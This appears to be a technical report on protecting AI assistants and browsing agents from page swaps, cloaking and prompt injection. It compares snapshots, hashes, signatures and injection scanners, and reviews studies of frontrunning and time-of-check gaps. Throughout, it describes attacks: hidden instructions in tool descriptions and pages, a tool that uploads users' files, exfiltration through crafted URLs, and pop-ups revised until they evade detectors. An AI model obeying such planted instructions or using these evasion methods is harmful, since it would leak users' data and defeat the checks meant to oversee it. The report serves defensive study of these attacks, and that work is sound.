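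For tool descriptions, a person can decide whether to accept a change. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) recommends that an AI application store the hash of the description the user approved and ask again if the description changes. Phones similarly ask the user when an app's update requests new permissions. However, the paper is mainly about text hidden in tool descriptions with invisible characters. If the approved description already contains such text, the hash will match even though the user never saw it.

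Users would see these requests more often if descriptions changed more often. Bharti followed the registry for 89 days and found that the descriptions of 3.3% of servers changed within 30 days. Across the registry, about two in every 1,000 descriptions changed each day. At that rate, a company using 50 servers would get one request about every ten days, which seems manageable. But the study covered only registry summaries of at most 100 characters. The longer tool descriptions that models read may change more often.

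The same study shows why a company shouldn't recheck only the servers that have changed most in the past. Rechecking the top 5% would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed later, mainly because few servers had any earlier changes. Bharti recommends a new scan whenever a description's hash changes, and regular scans of the full registry to cover new entries.

### What do versions, signatures and public logs prove?

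Other checks used on the web and in software can look similar to pinning but prove different things.

| Check | What a successful check proves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the scanned text | The model is reading the text that the scanner read | Harmful text that was there at the scan |
| Fixed software version | The software has the same version number | New answers from an online service that the software uses |
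| Subresource integrity | A script or style sheet matches the hash written in the page | An edit to the page itself, including that hash |
| Pinned tool description | The description is the one the user approved | A change in what the tool does |
| Website certificate | The server's operator controlled the domain when the certificate was issued | Any edit by the owner, an intruder or a new owner |
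| Signed web response | Someone with the signing key approved this content | A harmful edit signed by the owner or with a stolen key |
| Public transparency log | Someone recorded this entry, and everyone can see the same one | Changes to anything the log doesn't record |

Software developers often fix the version of a package so that an update can't change their program unexpectedly. Many package managers also store a hash, which would reveal a different file released under the same version number. Neither measure controls what a tool returns when a model uses it. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. In all ten tests from day 22 onward, the same seven tools gave different answers than they had at the start, although every server still reported its original version. The changes may have been harmless, because a tool that looks up current information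 should give new answers, but a malicious change could also leave the version number the same.

Subresource integrity protects a web page from changes to files on other companies' servers. The page's author writes each file's hash into the page, and the browser refuses to use a file that doesn't match its hash. This check would help if an intruder altered a script that the supplier's page loads from elsewhere, but not if the intruder edited the page itself. An AI tool that doesn't run scripts may not perform the check.

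A pinned tool description can stay the same while the tool's behavior changes. *ETDI* gives the example of an approved tool called "Daily Wallpaper" whose provider later makes it search the user's documents for financial terms and upload the files it finds. The hash still matches if the provider leaves the description unchanged. Hashing the program as well would reveal the change if the tool runs on the user's computer, but the user can't inspect a program that runs on the provider's server.

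Website certificates, which browsers use for secure connections, provide even less evidence that a page is unchanged. A certificate authority normally checks only that the applicant controls the domain, so someone who buys an expired domain can get a valid certificate for it. Carlini and colleagues did this for every expired domain they bought, using Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority. A browser or an AI system connecting to those domains would have made a valid secure connection even though the domains had changed owners.

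A website can also sign the content it sends with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the content and that nobody altered it afterward. If the company stored the supplier's public key on Monday, a stranger who later bought the domain could not produce a valid signature. If the company instead accepted any key with a valid certificate for the domain, the stranger could get a new certificate and pass the check. Neither check would reveal an edit by the supplier, who could sign Thursday's version too. An intruder could do the same if the server signs its pages automatically.

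A signature doesn't show that content is harmless, either. *MCPGuard* points out that signatures and hashes can validate a program's code, but attacks through tool descriptions depend on how a model interprets ordinary language. A supplier could sign a page that contains a hidden instruction, and the signature would still be valid.

A transparency log is a public list that people can add entries to, but nobody can remove entries unnoticed. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records website certificates. A company could watch it for new certificates on the supplier's domain, but many would be routine renewals. Carlini and colleagues suggest a similar log for datasets, recording each image's address, caption and hash, so that a dishonest maintainer could not secretly give different lists to different users.

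A small service called Hash Archive records the hashes of files at web addresses, partly to reveal changes that a site's owner hasn't announced. If it had recorded the supplier's page on Monday and Friday, the two hashes would show that the page had changed, but not whether the change was harmful.

A log also contains only what people choose to put in it. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions from 8,900 servers in the Model Context Protocol registry. The registry keeps earlier versions of each server's summary, package names and web addresses, but not of its tool definitions. Its records can therefore show that a server has moved to a new address, but not that a tool's definition has changed.

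## Does answering from a stored snapshot close the gap, and what does it cost?

A hash check can reveal that the supplier's page has changed, but the system still needs content to answer from. Some systems always use a stored copy. The software fetches the page once and stores the bytes, and a scanner reads the stored file instead of downloading the page again. If the file passes, the system attaches the verdict to it and gives the file to the model, along with the page's address and the fetch date.

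There is only one request, so x_u = x_s, and Thursday's edit can't reach the engineer until the company fetches the page again. The server may still use cloaking to send the company's software a special version of the page, but the scanner and the model both read that version.

Keeping the files also lets the company rescan every page without contacting any websites when it improves its scanner. But the gap reopens if the agent follows a link from the stored page to the live web, or if the software starts using a new copy before scanning it.

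### Harmful text that the scan misses

If the scanner misses a harmful hidden instruction, the assistant keeps reading it from the snapshot until the next refresh, even if the supplier fixes the live page within an hour.

Suppose an attacker changes the page for d hours, starting at a random time, and the company refreshes its copy every T hours. If d is shorter than T, the chance that a refresh captures the harmful text is d/T, and the captured copy then stays in use for T hours. The average exposure is therefore

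(d/T) × T = d

which is the same as with live fetches. With 40 reads a day, a two-hour swap affects about 3.3 reads if the assistant fetches pages live. With weekly refreshes, there is a 1.2% chance that it affects 280 reads, which also averages 3.3. If the scanner catches a share p of attacks, the average falls to (1 − p)d. Against swaps at random times, storing the page therefore reduces the average harm only because it lets the company scan the copy that the model reads.

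### Frontrunning the refresh

An attacker who knows the refresh schedule can do much better than that average. If the company refreshes its copies every Sunday at midnight, the attacker can change the page at 11:55 p.m. and restore it at 12:10 a.m. With live fetches, that 15-minute edit would affect less than one read on average, but if the scanner misses it, the stored copy will include the edit in a full week of reads, or 280.

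Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits to land just before a snapshot could get them into the snapshots of 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They called this attack frontrunning and proposed two defenses, both of which make the edits harder to time.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order instead of numerical order. The attacker would then know the day of the snapshot but not the hour, and would have to keep the edit in place for the whole run to be sure of success. If the run lasts D hours and reviewers take Δ hours to find a malicious edit, the share of articles protected is

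1 − Δ/D

Carlini and colleagues used an average review time of 2.5 hours and a 24-hour run, which gives about 89.5%. Their estimate assumes that each article is equally likely to come up at any time in the run, and that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore the edit after someone removes it.

The 89.5% estimate also applies one average review time to every article. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could choose articles or language editions with fewer reviewers. An edit that lasts 12 hours would have a 50% chance of entering the snapshot. The average seems low even for English Wikipedia, because about 32% of reversions in the study took more than an hour and about 10% took more than a day. On those figures, an edit made at the start of the run would stay live for an average of at least 2.6 of the 24 hours, and probably longer, so the estimate is slightly too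 high.

The second defense is a holding period. Wikipedia would copy an article, wait, apply any corrections made in the meantime, and then release the copy. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that moderators reverse in time from 50% to 90%. They would accept corrections only from trusted moderators, because attackers could otherwise use the holding period to remove genuine text.

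Both defenses work only if someone notices the edit and undoes it. Wikipedia has volunteers for this, but nobody will reverse an edit that the supplier makes to its own page. The company could instead fetch each new version twice, about a day apart and at random times, and accept only text that appears both times. This would usually stop the 15-minute edit, but Thursday's edit would pass because the attacker left it in place.

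### OpenAI's live and cached search

OpenAI's products offer both live pages and stored copies. The web search tool in its Responses API, an interface for software developers, has live internet access unless the developer turns it off. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide to building agents, also describes live search as the default, with an optional cached mode that searches saved web content.

Codex has the opposite default. For tasks on a user's own computer, it answers searches from an index that OpenAI maintains, according to OpenAI's *Config basics*. However, if the user gives Codex full access to the computer, search defaults to live pages. In the independent guide *Codex CLI Web Search Configuration*, Vaughan warns that users may not realize this. The switch to live pages is risky because an agent with full access can do the most damage if it obeys a hidden instruction.

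Some ChatGPT workspaces for businesses, schools and government agencies have a feature called offline web search, which uses only pages from OpenAI's index or cache. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* explains that the feature can't retrieve a page that is in neither.

| Product | Default | How to use only stored pages | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses API | Live | Turn off external web access | An older preview version of the tool ignores the setting and stays live |
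| OpenAI's agent-building service | Live | Choose cached mode | Saved pages may be out of date |
| Codex on the user's computer | Cached | Keep the default | Full access changes the default to live |
| ChatGPT with offline web search | Depends on the workspace | An administrator or OpenAI turns it on | No guaranteed refresh time for any page, and results may lack a date |

In cached mode, an attacker can't change what the model reads by editing the page just before a question. But the company's scan doesn't cover OpenAI's copy. If the company scanned the supplier's page on Monday, an attacker edited it on Thursday, and OpenAI copied it that evening, the assistant would read the edited version on Friday. The company can't choose which copy the model reads, and it can't tell whether OpenAI made the copy before or after the scan if the result has no date.

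The company therefore depends on whatever checks OpenAI makes. Vaughan describes cached pages as already sanitized, but OpenAI's *Config basics* says only that cached results reduce exposure to prompt injection from arbitrary live pages, and still advises users to treat those results as untrusted. OpenAI also warns on its offline search page that stored pages can contain malicious instructions.

Amazon Bedrock, a service for building applications with AI models, also reads from a stored snapshot by default when it searches the web. It needs a separate permission to access outside pages. If a page isn't in the snapshot, the model may tell the user it's missing or answer from the best information it has. If it answers anyway, an engineer might not realize that the assistant never read the supplier's instructions.

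### Does Codex's indexed mode read live pages?

Codex also gained an "indexed" mode in June 2026. According to Vaughan's *Indexed Web Search*, searches in this mode run live, but the agent can open only addresses that OpenAI's servers have approved.

Vaughan doesn't establish whether Codex then gets a stored copy of an approved page or a new one from the website. An edition of *Config basics* from before the mode's release covers only cached, live and disabled search. OpenAI's guide to building agents lists the same three choices, but for a different product, so it doesn't settle the question for Codex.

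If OpenAI returns stored copies in indexed mode, that mode blocks last-minute swaps, just like cached mode. If it approves an address and then fetches the live page, swaps remain possible because the address can stay approved after the page changes. Until OpenAI clarifies which it does, a company should assume that indexed mode may fetch live pages.

A website owner could test whether Codex's indexed mode opens live pages or stored copies by waiting for OpenAI to index a page, changing one distinctive word, and asking Codex in that mode to open the page. If Codex reported the new word and the server logged a request at that moment, the page was probably live. The old word would suggest a stored copy.

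Answering from stored pages would still leave some exposure, because the live search results contain extracts from websites. Vaughan acknowledges that these extracts can carry hidden instructions.

### Preventing leaks and preventing swaps

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode also limits browsing to cached pages, but its purpose is to stop private data from leaking. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as an optional setting for people who need stricter security. The mode also turns off several features that connect to outside services, including Deep Research and Agent Mode. OpenAI introduced it for organizations in February and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

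A web request can leak data even if the page that comes back is harmless. For example, a hidden instruction could tell ChatGPT to open an address on the attacker's website with the user's private information added to the end. The attacker could then read that information in the server's log. In Lockdown Mode, browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network, so this method fails even if the model follows the instruction.

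Lockdown Mode doesn't guarantee that the cached page is accurate. If OpenAI copied the supplier's page after someone changed the voltage, ChatGPT could still repeat the wrong number. The hidden line in the supplier example is also an instruction to send an email, not to make a web request. Administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within them, remain available in Lockdown Mode, so they would need to block sending email separately.

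A live fetch with a hash check stops the model from reading a changed page, but it doesn't protect against leaks, because the request has already reached the website by the time the system compares the hashes. For web browsing, answering only from a company's own scanned snapshots protects against both changed pages and leaks, as long as the assistant never fetches a missing page on request.

### How often is a stored copy out of date?

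Suppose a page changes at random at an average rate of c times a day, and the company refreshes its copy every T days. The chance that the page hasn't changed by a days after the refresh is exp(−ca). Averaging this over the time between refreshes gives the fraction of the time that the copy is current:

(1 − exp(−cT))/(cT)

A page that changes once every ten days on average has c = 0.1. Its stored copy is current 72% of the time with weekly refreshes and 95% with daily ones.

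The table applies the formula to the half-lives that Mansoor and colleagues estimated for pages that answer different types of questions.

| Type of question | Half-life | Hourly refresh | Daily refresh | Weekly refresh | Monthly refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and definitions | 22 days | Over 99% | 98% | 90% | 65% |
| Company facts and policies | 16 days | Over 99% | 98% | 86% | 56% |
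| News and finance | 15 hours | 98% | 60% | 13% | 3% |
| Live scores and prices | 3 hours | 89% | 18% | 3% | 1% |

The half-lives are rough, and the table counts a copy as out of date after any change to the page's main text, even a trivial one.

### How outdated pages affect answers

An outdated page can make a model give a worse answer than it would have given with no page at all. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the Chevron doctrine, under which judges had deferred to federal agencies. Despite the study's title, no attacker was involved. The researchers gave the model a short statement of the old advice or rule, taken from official sources. They counted an answer as poisoned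 only if the model answered correctly without the statement and incorrectly after reading it.

In one test, the researchers gave two models an outdated statement with its year but didn't tell them to follow it. A Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and a Qwen model changed 37%. These rates rose to 66% and 75% when the researchers told the models to follow the documentation if it conflicted with their own knowledge. Many real assistants would receive a weaker instruction than that, so the lower rates are a better guide to ordinary use.

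With the stronger instruction, rates across four open models and the four subjects ranged from 17% to 91%. Rates were lowest for software, at 17–35%, which is somewhat reassuring for technical documentation. GPT-5.5, a more capable model, still abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading an outdated statement. When the researchers supplied current information instead, the open models followed it in 97–100% of trials, so relying on a document can help or hurt accuracy, depending on whether the document is current.

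These rates don't show how often a maintenance assistant would fail. The model may have no information about the controller the engineer asks about, so it would have no correct initial answer to change. An outdated page would still produce an outdated answer, but the study wouldn't count that answer as poisoned.

A snapshot system can tell the model when it fetched a page, but Ahmed and colleagues found that dates alone have little effect. In 50 of their cases, they gave models the same old document twice and changed only the date of the question, so that the advice was valid the first time and out of date the second. The models usually didn't adjust their answers enough. When the prompt also gave the date the advice stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model did so in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when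 it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

The note "these steps apply only to controllers with software before version 4" is more useful to a model than the note "fetched on Monday", and the supplier can put it on its page. A company that keeps several versions of a page can also mark the earlier ones as replaced, but it can't tell whether its newest copy is out of date without contacting the website.

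Ahmed and colleagues also tried to keep outdated documents away from the model. Their software ranked one current and two outdated documents by relevance and date. With accurate dates, this ranking reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move outdated documents up the ranking. The method would therefore do little for systems whose cached results lack dates, as OpenAI's offline search results sometimes do.

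### Choosing how long to keep a copy

Mansoor and colleagues built a system called FreshCache that sets a different age limit for each type of question. It stores finished answers, the lists of addresses that searches return, and the text of pages. When a new question closely resembles an earlier one, FreshCache estimates the chance that the stored item is out of date as

1 − 2^(−ma/h)

where a is the item's age, h is the half-life for that type of question, and m is 1.5 for answers, 1.2 for lists and 1 for pages. It reuses an answer only if this chance is at most 10%. The limits are 20% for lists and 35% for pages. Solving the formula for a gives the oldest item that FreshCache would reuse:

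| Type of question | Stored answer | Stored list of addresses | Stored page |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and definitions | 2.2 days | 5.9 days | 14 days |
| Company facts and policies | 1.6 days | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| News and finance | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 9 hours |
| Live scores and prices | 18 minutes | 48 minutes | 1.9 hours |

Mansoor and colleagues simulated 31,201 questions using real pages refetched a day later. With these rules, FreshCache avoided 98% of searches, and 3.3% of the results it reused came from pages that had changed. A version using machine learning to estimate the risk avoided 97% of searches with an error rate of 0.1%. A simpler cache with a fixed time limit for each type of question avoided 72% of searches with an error rate of 14.9%.

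FreshCache, which Mansoor and colleagues designed to save time and money, not to stop attacks, can skip a search and still fetch pages from the live web. Its machine-learning version gave a stored answer to only 4,131 questions, or 13%. For most of the others, it reused a stored list of addresses and fetched any page for which it had no recent copy. An attacker could still change such a page after FreshCache stores its address and before it fetches the content.

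The 0.1% error rate also didn't hold for other questions. On EvolvingQA, a separate test, the machine-learning version reused results for 15.6% of questions, and 29.2% of those led to a wrong answer that a new search would have avoided. On DailyQA, which covers sports, finance and current events, it reused almost nothing, while the simpler rules reused results for 25.1% of questions, with a 16.3% error rate. A company would need to test any age limits on its own pages and questions before relying on them.

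A holding period widens the difference between documentation and news. Holding each new copy for w days multiplies the fraction of time that it is current by exp(−cw). For company facts and policies, which are probably the closest match to the supplier's documentation, a one-day hold lowers that fraction from 98% to 94% with daily refreshes. For news, the same hold lowers it from 98% to 32% with hourly refreshes.

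Daily refreshes with a one-day hold are reasonable for most documentation. For an index of 10,000 pages, that means 10,000 fetches a day. Refreshing as many news pages every hour would take 240,000 fetches a day and leave little time for anyone to review a suspicious change. News assistants will often have to read pages live or accept very recent copies that have passed only an automated scan.

Safety corrections can't wait a day either. When a supplier announces one, the company should let its staff request an immediate refresh. It should also stop the assistant from using the old copy until the new one has passed its scan.

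## What can be checked when the page must be read live?

An assistant can't rely on a stored copy for live prices, breaking news or a safety correction that a supplier published an hour ago. It has to read the page as it is now. The safest way to do this is to request the page once and use that single response for both the scan and the answer. For the supplier's page on Friday, it works as follows:

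1. The software requests the page and saves the response.
2. It extracts the text that the model will read.
3. The scanner checks that text.
4. If the text passes, the software gives the same text to the model without contacting the website again.

Monday's verdict no longer matters, because the scanner and the model read the same response. That response includes Thursday's edit, and the scanner would read the edit even if the attacker had made it only a minute earlier. For the same reason, the attacker can't use cloaking to show the scanner and the model different pages.

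The protection disappears if the software gives the scanner the page's address instead of its text, because the scanner and the assistant then request the page separately. The server could send a harmless page in reply to the first request and a harmful one in reply to the second, without having to recognize the scanner.

### Redirects, scripts and content that loads later

If the website returns a redirect, the software should check the new address against its rules before following it, and then scan the final page.

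Scripts complicate the second step. The software can ignore them and extract only the text in the HTML file, but many pages contain little text until their scripts run. If it runs the scripts in a browser, it has to scan the finished page, because a script in a harmless-looking file could later load a hidden instruction from another server, and a scan of the file alone would miss it. For a simple question, the software can wait for the page to load, capture its text, close the page, and use that capture for both the scan and the answer.

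A web-browsing agent keeps the page open. Scrolling may load more text, and a click may open a new panel, so the software has to scan each new capture before the model reads it. If it scans only the first capture, it is again relying on an outdated scan result.

The scanner also has to read the page in the same form as the agent. Some agents read HTML, while others read a screenshot, simplified text in Markdown format, or an accessibility tree, which is the outline of text and buttons that browsers build for screen readers. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that converting a page from one form to another can remove or alter an injection. A scan of the HTML may therefore give the wrong verdict on the screenshot.

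Sometimes the scanner needs more information than the model receives. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested pop-ups with ordinary messages, such as a request to sign in again. The button led to a fake sign-in page, a malicious download or a page requesting permissions. Its destination appeared only in the HTML, so a scanner that read only the screenshot could not detect it. For agents that click, the scanner should check link and button destinations as well as the visible page.

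### How accurate are the scanners?

Chen and colleagues built their test from 38,675 pairs of pages, each made up of a page with an injection and a copy without it. Most of the injections came from live websites that a deployed browser agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026. The table gives results for the HTML version of the pages. The middle column is calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

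| Scanner | Injections caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |

Chen and colleagues trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model, on other pairs from the same collection, which gave it an advantage over the general-purpose models. Its false-alarm rate rose to 7.4% when it read the same pages as Markdown. The detection rates for all five scanners may also be too high, because the collection includes only injections that an earlier classifier or a search for suspicious phrases had flagged and a panel of three language models had then confirmed. Undetected attacks are therefore missing. The clean pages, however, may be harder than average, because they are copies of attacked pages and keep all their ordinary instructions.

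If these rates applied to the maintenance assistant, which reads 40 pages a day, GPT-6 Astra would wrongly flag almost six pages a day and BrowseSafe-Guard about one every two days. If attacks are rare, most warnings from either scanner would be false alarms. For example, if one page in 1,000 contains an injection, about one in 15 of BrowseSafe-Guard's warnings would be real, compared with one in 150 of GPT-6 Astra's.

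A scanner that divides pages into segments has more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a share q of harmless segments, independently of one another, then its chance of wrongly flagging a page with n segments is

1 − (1 − q)^n

*WAInjectBench* (2025) applies this formula to a collection of comments and software issues that averaged 6.7 segments per page. A false-alarm rate of 2.48% per segment becomes about 15.5% per page. A company should therefore ask a vendor whether its false-alarm rate is per page or per segment.

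Good results on one test may not carry over to another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors on the kinds of text that agents receive from their tools. Liu adjusted each detector to flag 1% of harmless texts, then measured how many injections it caught. One detector, PIGuard, caught 95.1% on BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo, which simulates an agent's office and banking tasks. At its normal setting, PIGuard also flagged the tool message "Password updated" and would have interrupted about 60% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks.

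Horizon-Labs was the best detector on AgentDojo, where it caught 82.2% of the injections. It caught every injection in a test with customer-service tools, but only 37.7% on BIPIA. Liu attributes such differences mainly to the form of the training examples. Horizon-Labs was trained on text like the text in an agent's tools, whereas PIGuard was trained on full BIPIA inputs. For the maintenance assistant, a test on real supplier pages with a few planted injections would be more informative than any published ranking.

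Technical documentation may be an especially difficult case. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on harmless text related to security. Two models trained to detect injections blocked 38% and 47% of it. Two general safety classifiers blocked only 15% and 18% but caught far fewer attacks. Raising the blocking threshold didn't solve the problem for the detectors the study fine-tuned, because about a third of the harmless texts they blocked scored above 0.9 out of 1. A supplier's page about resetting passwords or replacing a controller's software could easily resemble these harmless texts.

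These tests mostly use fixed attacks, but someone who controls a page can keep rewriting it. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues had a language model revise their pop-ups up to ten times against each defense. With SnapGuard, which examines screenshots, protecting one type of agent, the original pop-ups succeeded in 15.9% of runs and the revised ones in 80.6%. The researchers then trained another detector on the original pop-ups. It stopped all of those attacks but wrongly flagged 77% of similar harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 39% for the other.

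The revised attacks used information that a real attacker might not have. The language model received a description of each defense and, in many cases, the defense's explanation of why it had blocked an attempt. The agent also ran on a fairly small open model. But an attacker who knows which open-source detector a company uses can run their own copy and revise a page until it passes.

A separate scan for injections can help even if the model doing the task can already recognize them and performs the scan itself. Chen and colleagues found that some models correctly identified an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while carrying out a task.

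Scanning every page adds a delay, but a specialized detector can keep it short. *Gate AI* (2026), its developers' own evaluation of a commercial-style detector, reports a median of 53 milliseconds and an average of 104 milliseconds per scan, with 5% of scans taking more than 571 milliseconds. An engineer wouldn't notice the average delay on one page, but it would add up to about five seconds for a research agent that opened 50 pages one after another. Using a large general-purpose model as the scanner would take longer and require paying for a second model to read every page.

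### Comparing copies sent to different visitors

Fetching the page once ensures that the scanner and the model read the same copy, but people may see a different one. The flattering résumé that SPLX's server showed only to AI tools would pass a scan for hidden commands because it contained none. To detect such a page, the software can request it again as a different kind of visitor and compare the two copies. The model should receive only the first copy, which the scanner has checked.

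The second request has to look different enough from the first that the server doesn't recognize the agent. Zychlinski lists clues that servers can use to recognize agents, including their browser labels, network addresses that belong to data centers, and a setting that reveals when software is controlling a browser. Some AI companies publish their agents' labels and addresses. If the second request changes only the browser label, the server may still recognize the data center address.

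*PhishParrot* (2025) describes a similar method used against cloaked phishing sites, in which a crawler adapts its browser profile to each suspicious site so that it looks like one of the site's intended victims. A crawler that always visits from the same known environment is easier to fool. If the intended victim is an AI agent, the assistant's normal request already looks like the victim's, so the second request should look like it comes from a person using a home internet connection. If both requests looked like an agent's, they might receive the same harmful page, and there would be no difference to detect.

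| Agent's copy | Ordinary browser's copy | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an extra instruction | Doesn't contain it | Cloaking, or an edit between the two requests |
| Contains a harmful instruction | Contains the same instruction | A harmful page that everyone receives |
| Gives a different price or measurement | Gives the local version | Personalization, or cloaking with false information |
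| Has no useful text | Has the full article | The website blocks automated visitors |

The second row describes the kind of swap in the supplier example. Thursday's edit reaches everyone, so comparing Friday's copies would not reveal it. Comparison can supplement scanning but can't replace it.

Personalized pages cause most of the difficulty. Websites change their language, currency, advertisements and privacy notices according to the visitor's location, and some show two groups of visitors different designs to see which works better. The supplier might legitimately show European visitors instructions for 230 volts and American visitors instructions for 120, and an attacker who inserted a false voltage would produce the same kind of difference.

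The software can reduce these false alarms by making both requests at the same time and from the same country. It can also request a third copy, again identifying itself as the agent. If the two copies sent to the agent also differ from each other, the cause is more likely to be a rotating advertisement than cloaking. However, each extra request adds delay and puts more load on the website.

Pages behind a login are much harder to compare. A visitor without the engineer's account would receive only the login page, and a visitor using it would be identifiable as the same customer. If a link works only once, the comparison request could use it up before the assistant needs it.

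When the copies differ, the software could give the model only the text that appears in both. This would remove an instruction that only agents receive, along with most advertisements. It would also remove the voltage from the supplier's page if the two visitors saw different values. For a question about voltage, showing the engineer both values with the source of each would be better.

Zychlinski suggests making cloaking harder by varying an agent's browser settings so that it blends in with human visitors. A server that can't recognize the agent can't send it a special page. But honest websites couldn't recognize the agent either, and some have good reasons to limit automated visits.

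### Agents that read first and act later

An agent may read a page correctly, spend several seconds deciding what to do, and act after the page has changed. Two studies have measured this problem, but only over gaps of seconds between an agent's steps, so their figures don't measure how often a page changes in the days between indexing and retrieval.

In the first study, Lilienthal and Hong built TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks in banking, travel, office software and the messaging service Slack. Each task takes at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that 56 of the tasks could go wrong if someone changed the data between calls. For example, an agent might find a free hour in a calendar and book a meeting there after someone else has filled it. They tested three defenses with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

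| Defense | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage risky sequences | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Monitoring | Software looks for pairs of tool calls that could be risky | It detected 25% of cases in the reference sequences and 14% in the agent's own |
| Fused tools | Software runs two calls as one operation | The average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |
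| All three | The software combines them | Executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8% |

Rewriting the requests made little difference, probably because they were already specific and left little choice of tools. The monitor did poorly because it judged each pair of tools only by their descriptions, without considering the user's request.

The final result, a fall from 12% to 8% in executed runs, is harder to interpret. Manual checking found vulnerabilities in 55 of 66 plans, or 83%, so the 12% must come from a different count. A monitor that detects 14% of those 55 cases would flag about eight, which is 12% of 66. If the 12% came from the monitor, the fall to 8% covers only the vulnerabilities it can detect, and most of the others may remain. Even at face value, the improvement amounts to about three tasks.

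Fusing tools gave the clearest benefit. The times in the table come from the Slack tasks, and in the combined test the gap fell by a similar amount, from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. Fusing removes the model's thinking time between the two calls, so it suits checks that ordinary software can make without the model. For example, if a single tool fetches a page, scans it and returns only the scanned text, the model has no opportunity to request the page again after the scan.

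The second study, by Jiang and colleagues, tested ten open-source browser agents on a benchmark called DynWeb. It contains nine specially built pages and five real websites, including Amazon and Yahoo Finance. The pages change in three ways while the agent is deciding what to do:

- The layout changes, as when a subscription pop-up covers the link that the agent is about to click.
- A value changes. In one case, the user sets a limit of $600 for a plane ticket, and the price rises from $500 to $700.
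- A step expires, such as a login code that is valid for only a short time.

| Agents | Layout changes that caused a mistake | Value changes that caused a mistake | Expired steps that caused a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E, Browser-Use, WebVoyager | 0 of 5 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 2 |
| Agent-S, Bytebot, Cua, Midscene, UI-TARS-desktop, and sample agents from Anthropic and OpenAI | 5 of 5 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 2 |

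The three agents in the first row select a button or link by its identity in the page's code. If a pop-up covers the link, they still click the link. The other seven click a position on the screen, so they hit whatever is there at that moment. Midscene reads the page's code too, but it made the same mistakes because it clicks by position. Neither way of clicking helped when the price changed, because the correct button now bought a ticket that was too expensive.

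These results show that ordinary page changes can mislead every agent tested, but they don't show how often this happens in normal use. On the specially built pages, the researchers timed the changes to happen while the agent was planning. Some of the mistakes were also minor. For example, an agent failed the Yahoo Finance case if it reported a share price that had changed a few seconds earlier.

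### Checking the page just before acting

Jiang and colleagues then added a check to OpenAI's sample agent, which had failed all 14 cases. While the agent plans, software in the browser records changes to the page's text, structure and layout. If the software finds a relevant change in this record just before the agent acts, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

The researchers ran each case ten times, and the check prevented the mistake in all 140 runs. Telling the agent in its instructions to watch for page changes had no measurable effect. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, while the model typically took 5 to 15 seconds to plan.

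A page can still change after the check and before the click, a gap of about 0.13 seconds. Suppose the agent's planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b seconds, and the remaining gap lasts w seconds. An attacker who schedules a change in advance can hit the gap with a probability of at most

w/(b − a)

With planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, the formula gives a success rate of 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In a test of 1,000 attempts, the attack worked twice when the change always came after 13 seconds, and three times when it came at a random time. Real planning times don't fit the formula exactly, which may explain the lower success rate. An attacker can try again on every page the agent opens, but a change that comes too early cancels the action and alerts the user.

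The study measured how often the check prevented mistakes, but not how often the agent then finished its task. If the check stops the agent from using an expired login code, for example, the user still isn't logged in. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can also interrupt the agent, but they don't report how often. On a page with a live price, almost every action could trigger an alert.

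A more selective check would test whether the change matters. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to publish a data snapshot because it has passed validation. A routine audit entry gives the snapshot a new version number, and so does a failed validation. Checking the version number would stop the agent in both cases, while checking the validation result would stop it only after the failure. For the plane ticket, the software could check that the price is still at most $600 and ignore the advertisements. Someone must identify the important condition beforehand, which is easier for a price limit than for a long page of instructions.

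*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) uses a model to judge whether the target of an agent's click is still there. The model receives the screenshot the agent used to plan, the current screen with the intended click marked, and close-ups of that spot in both, so it can judge the target even if something else on the screen has moved.

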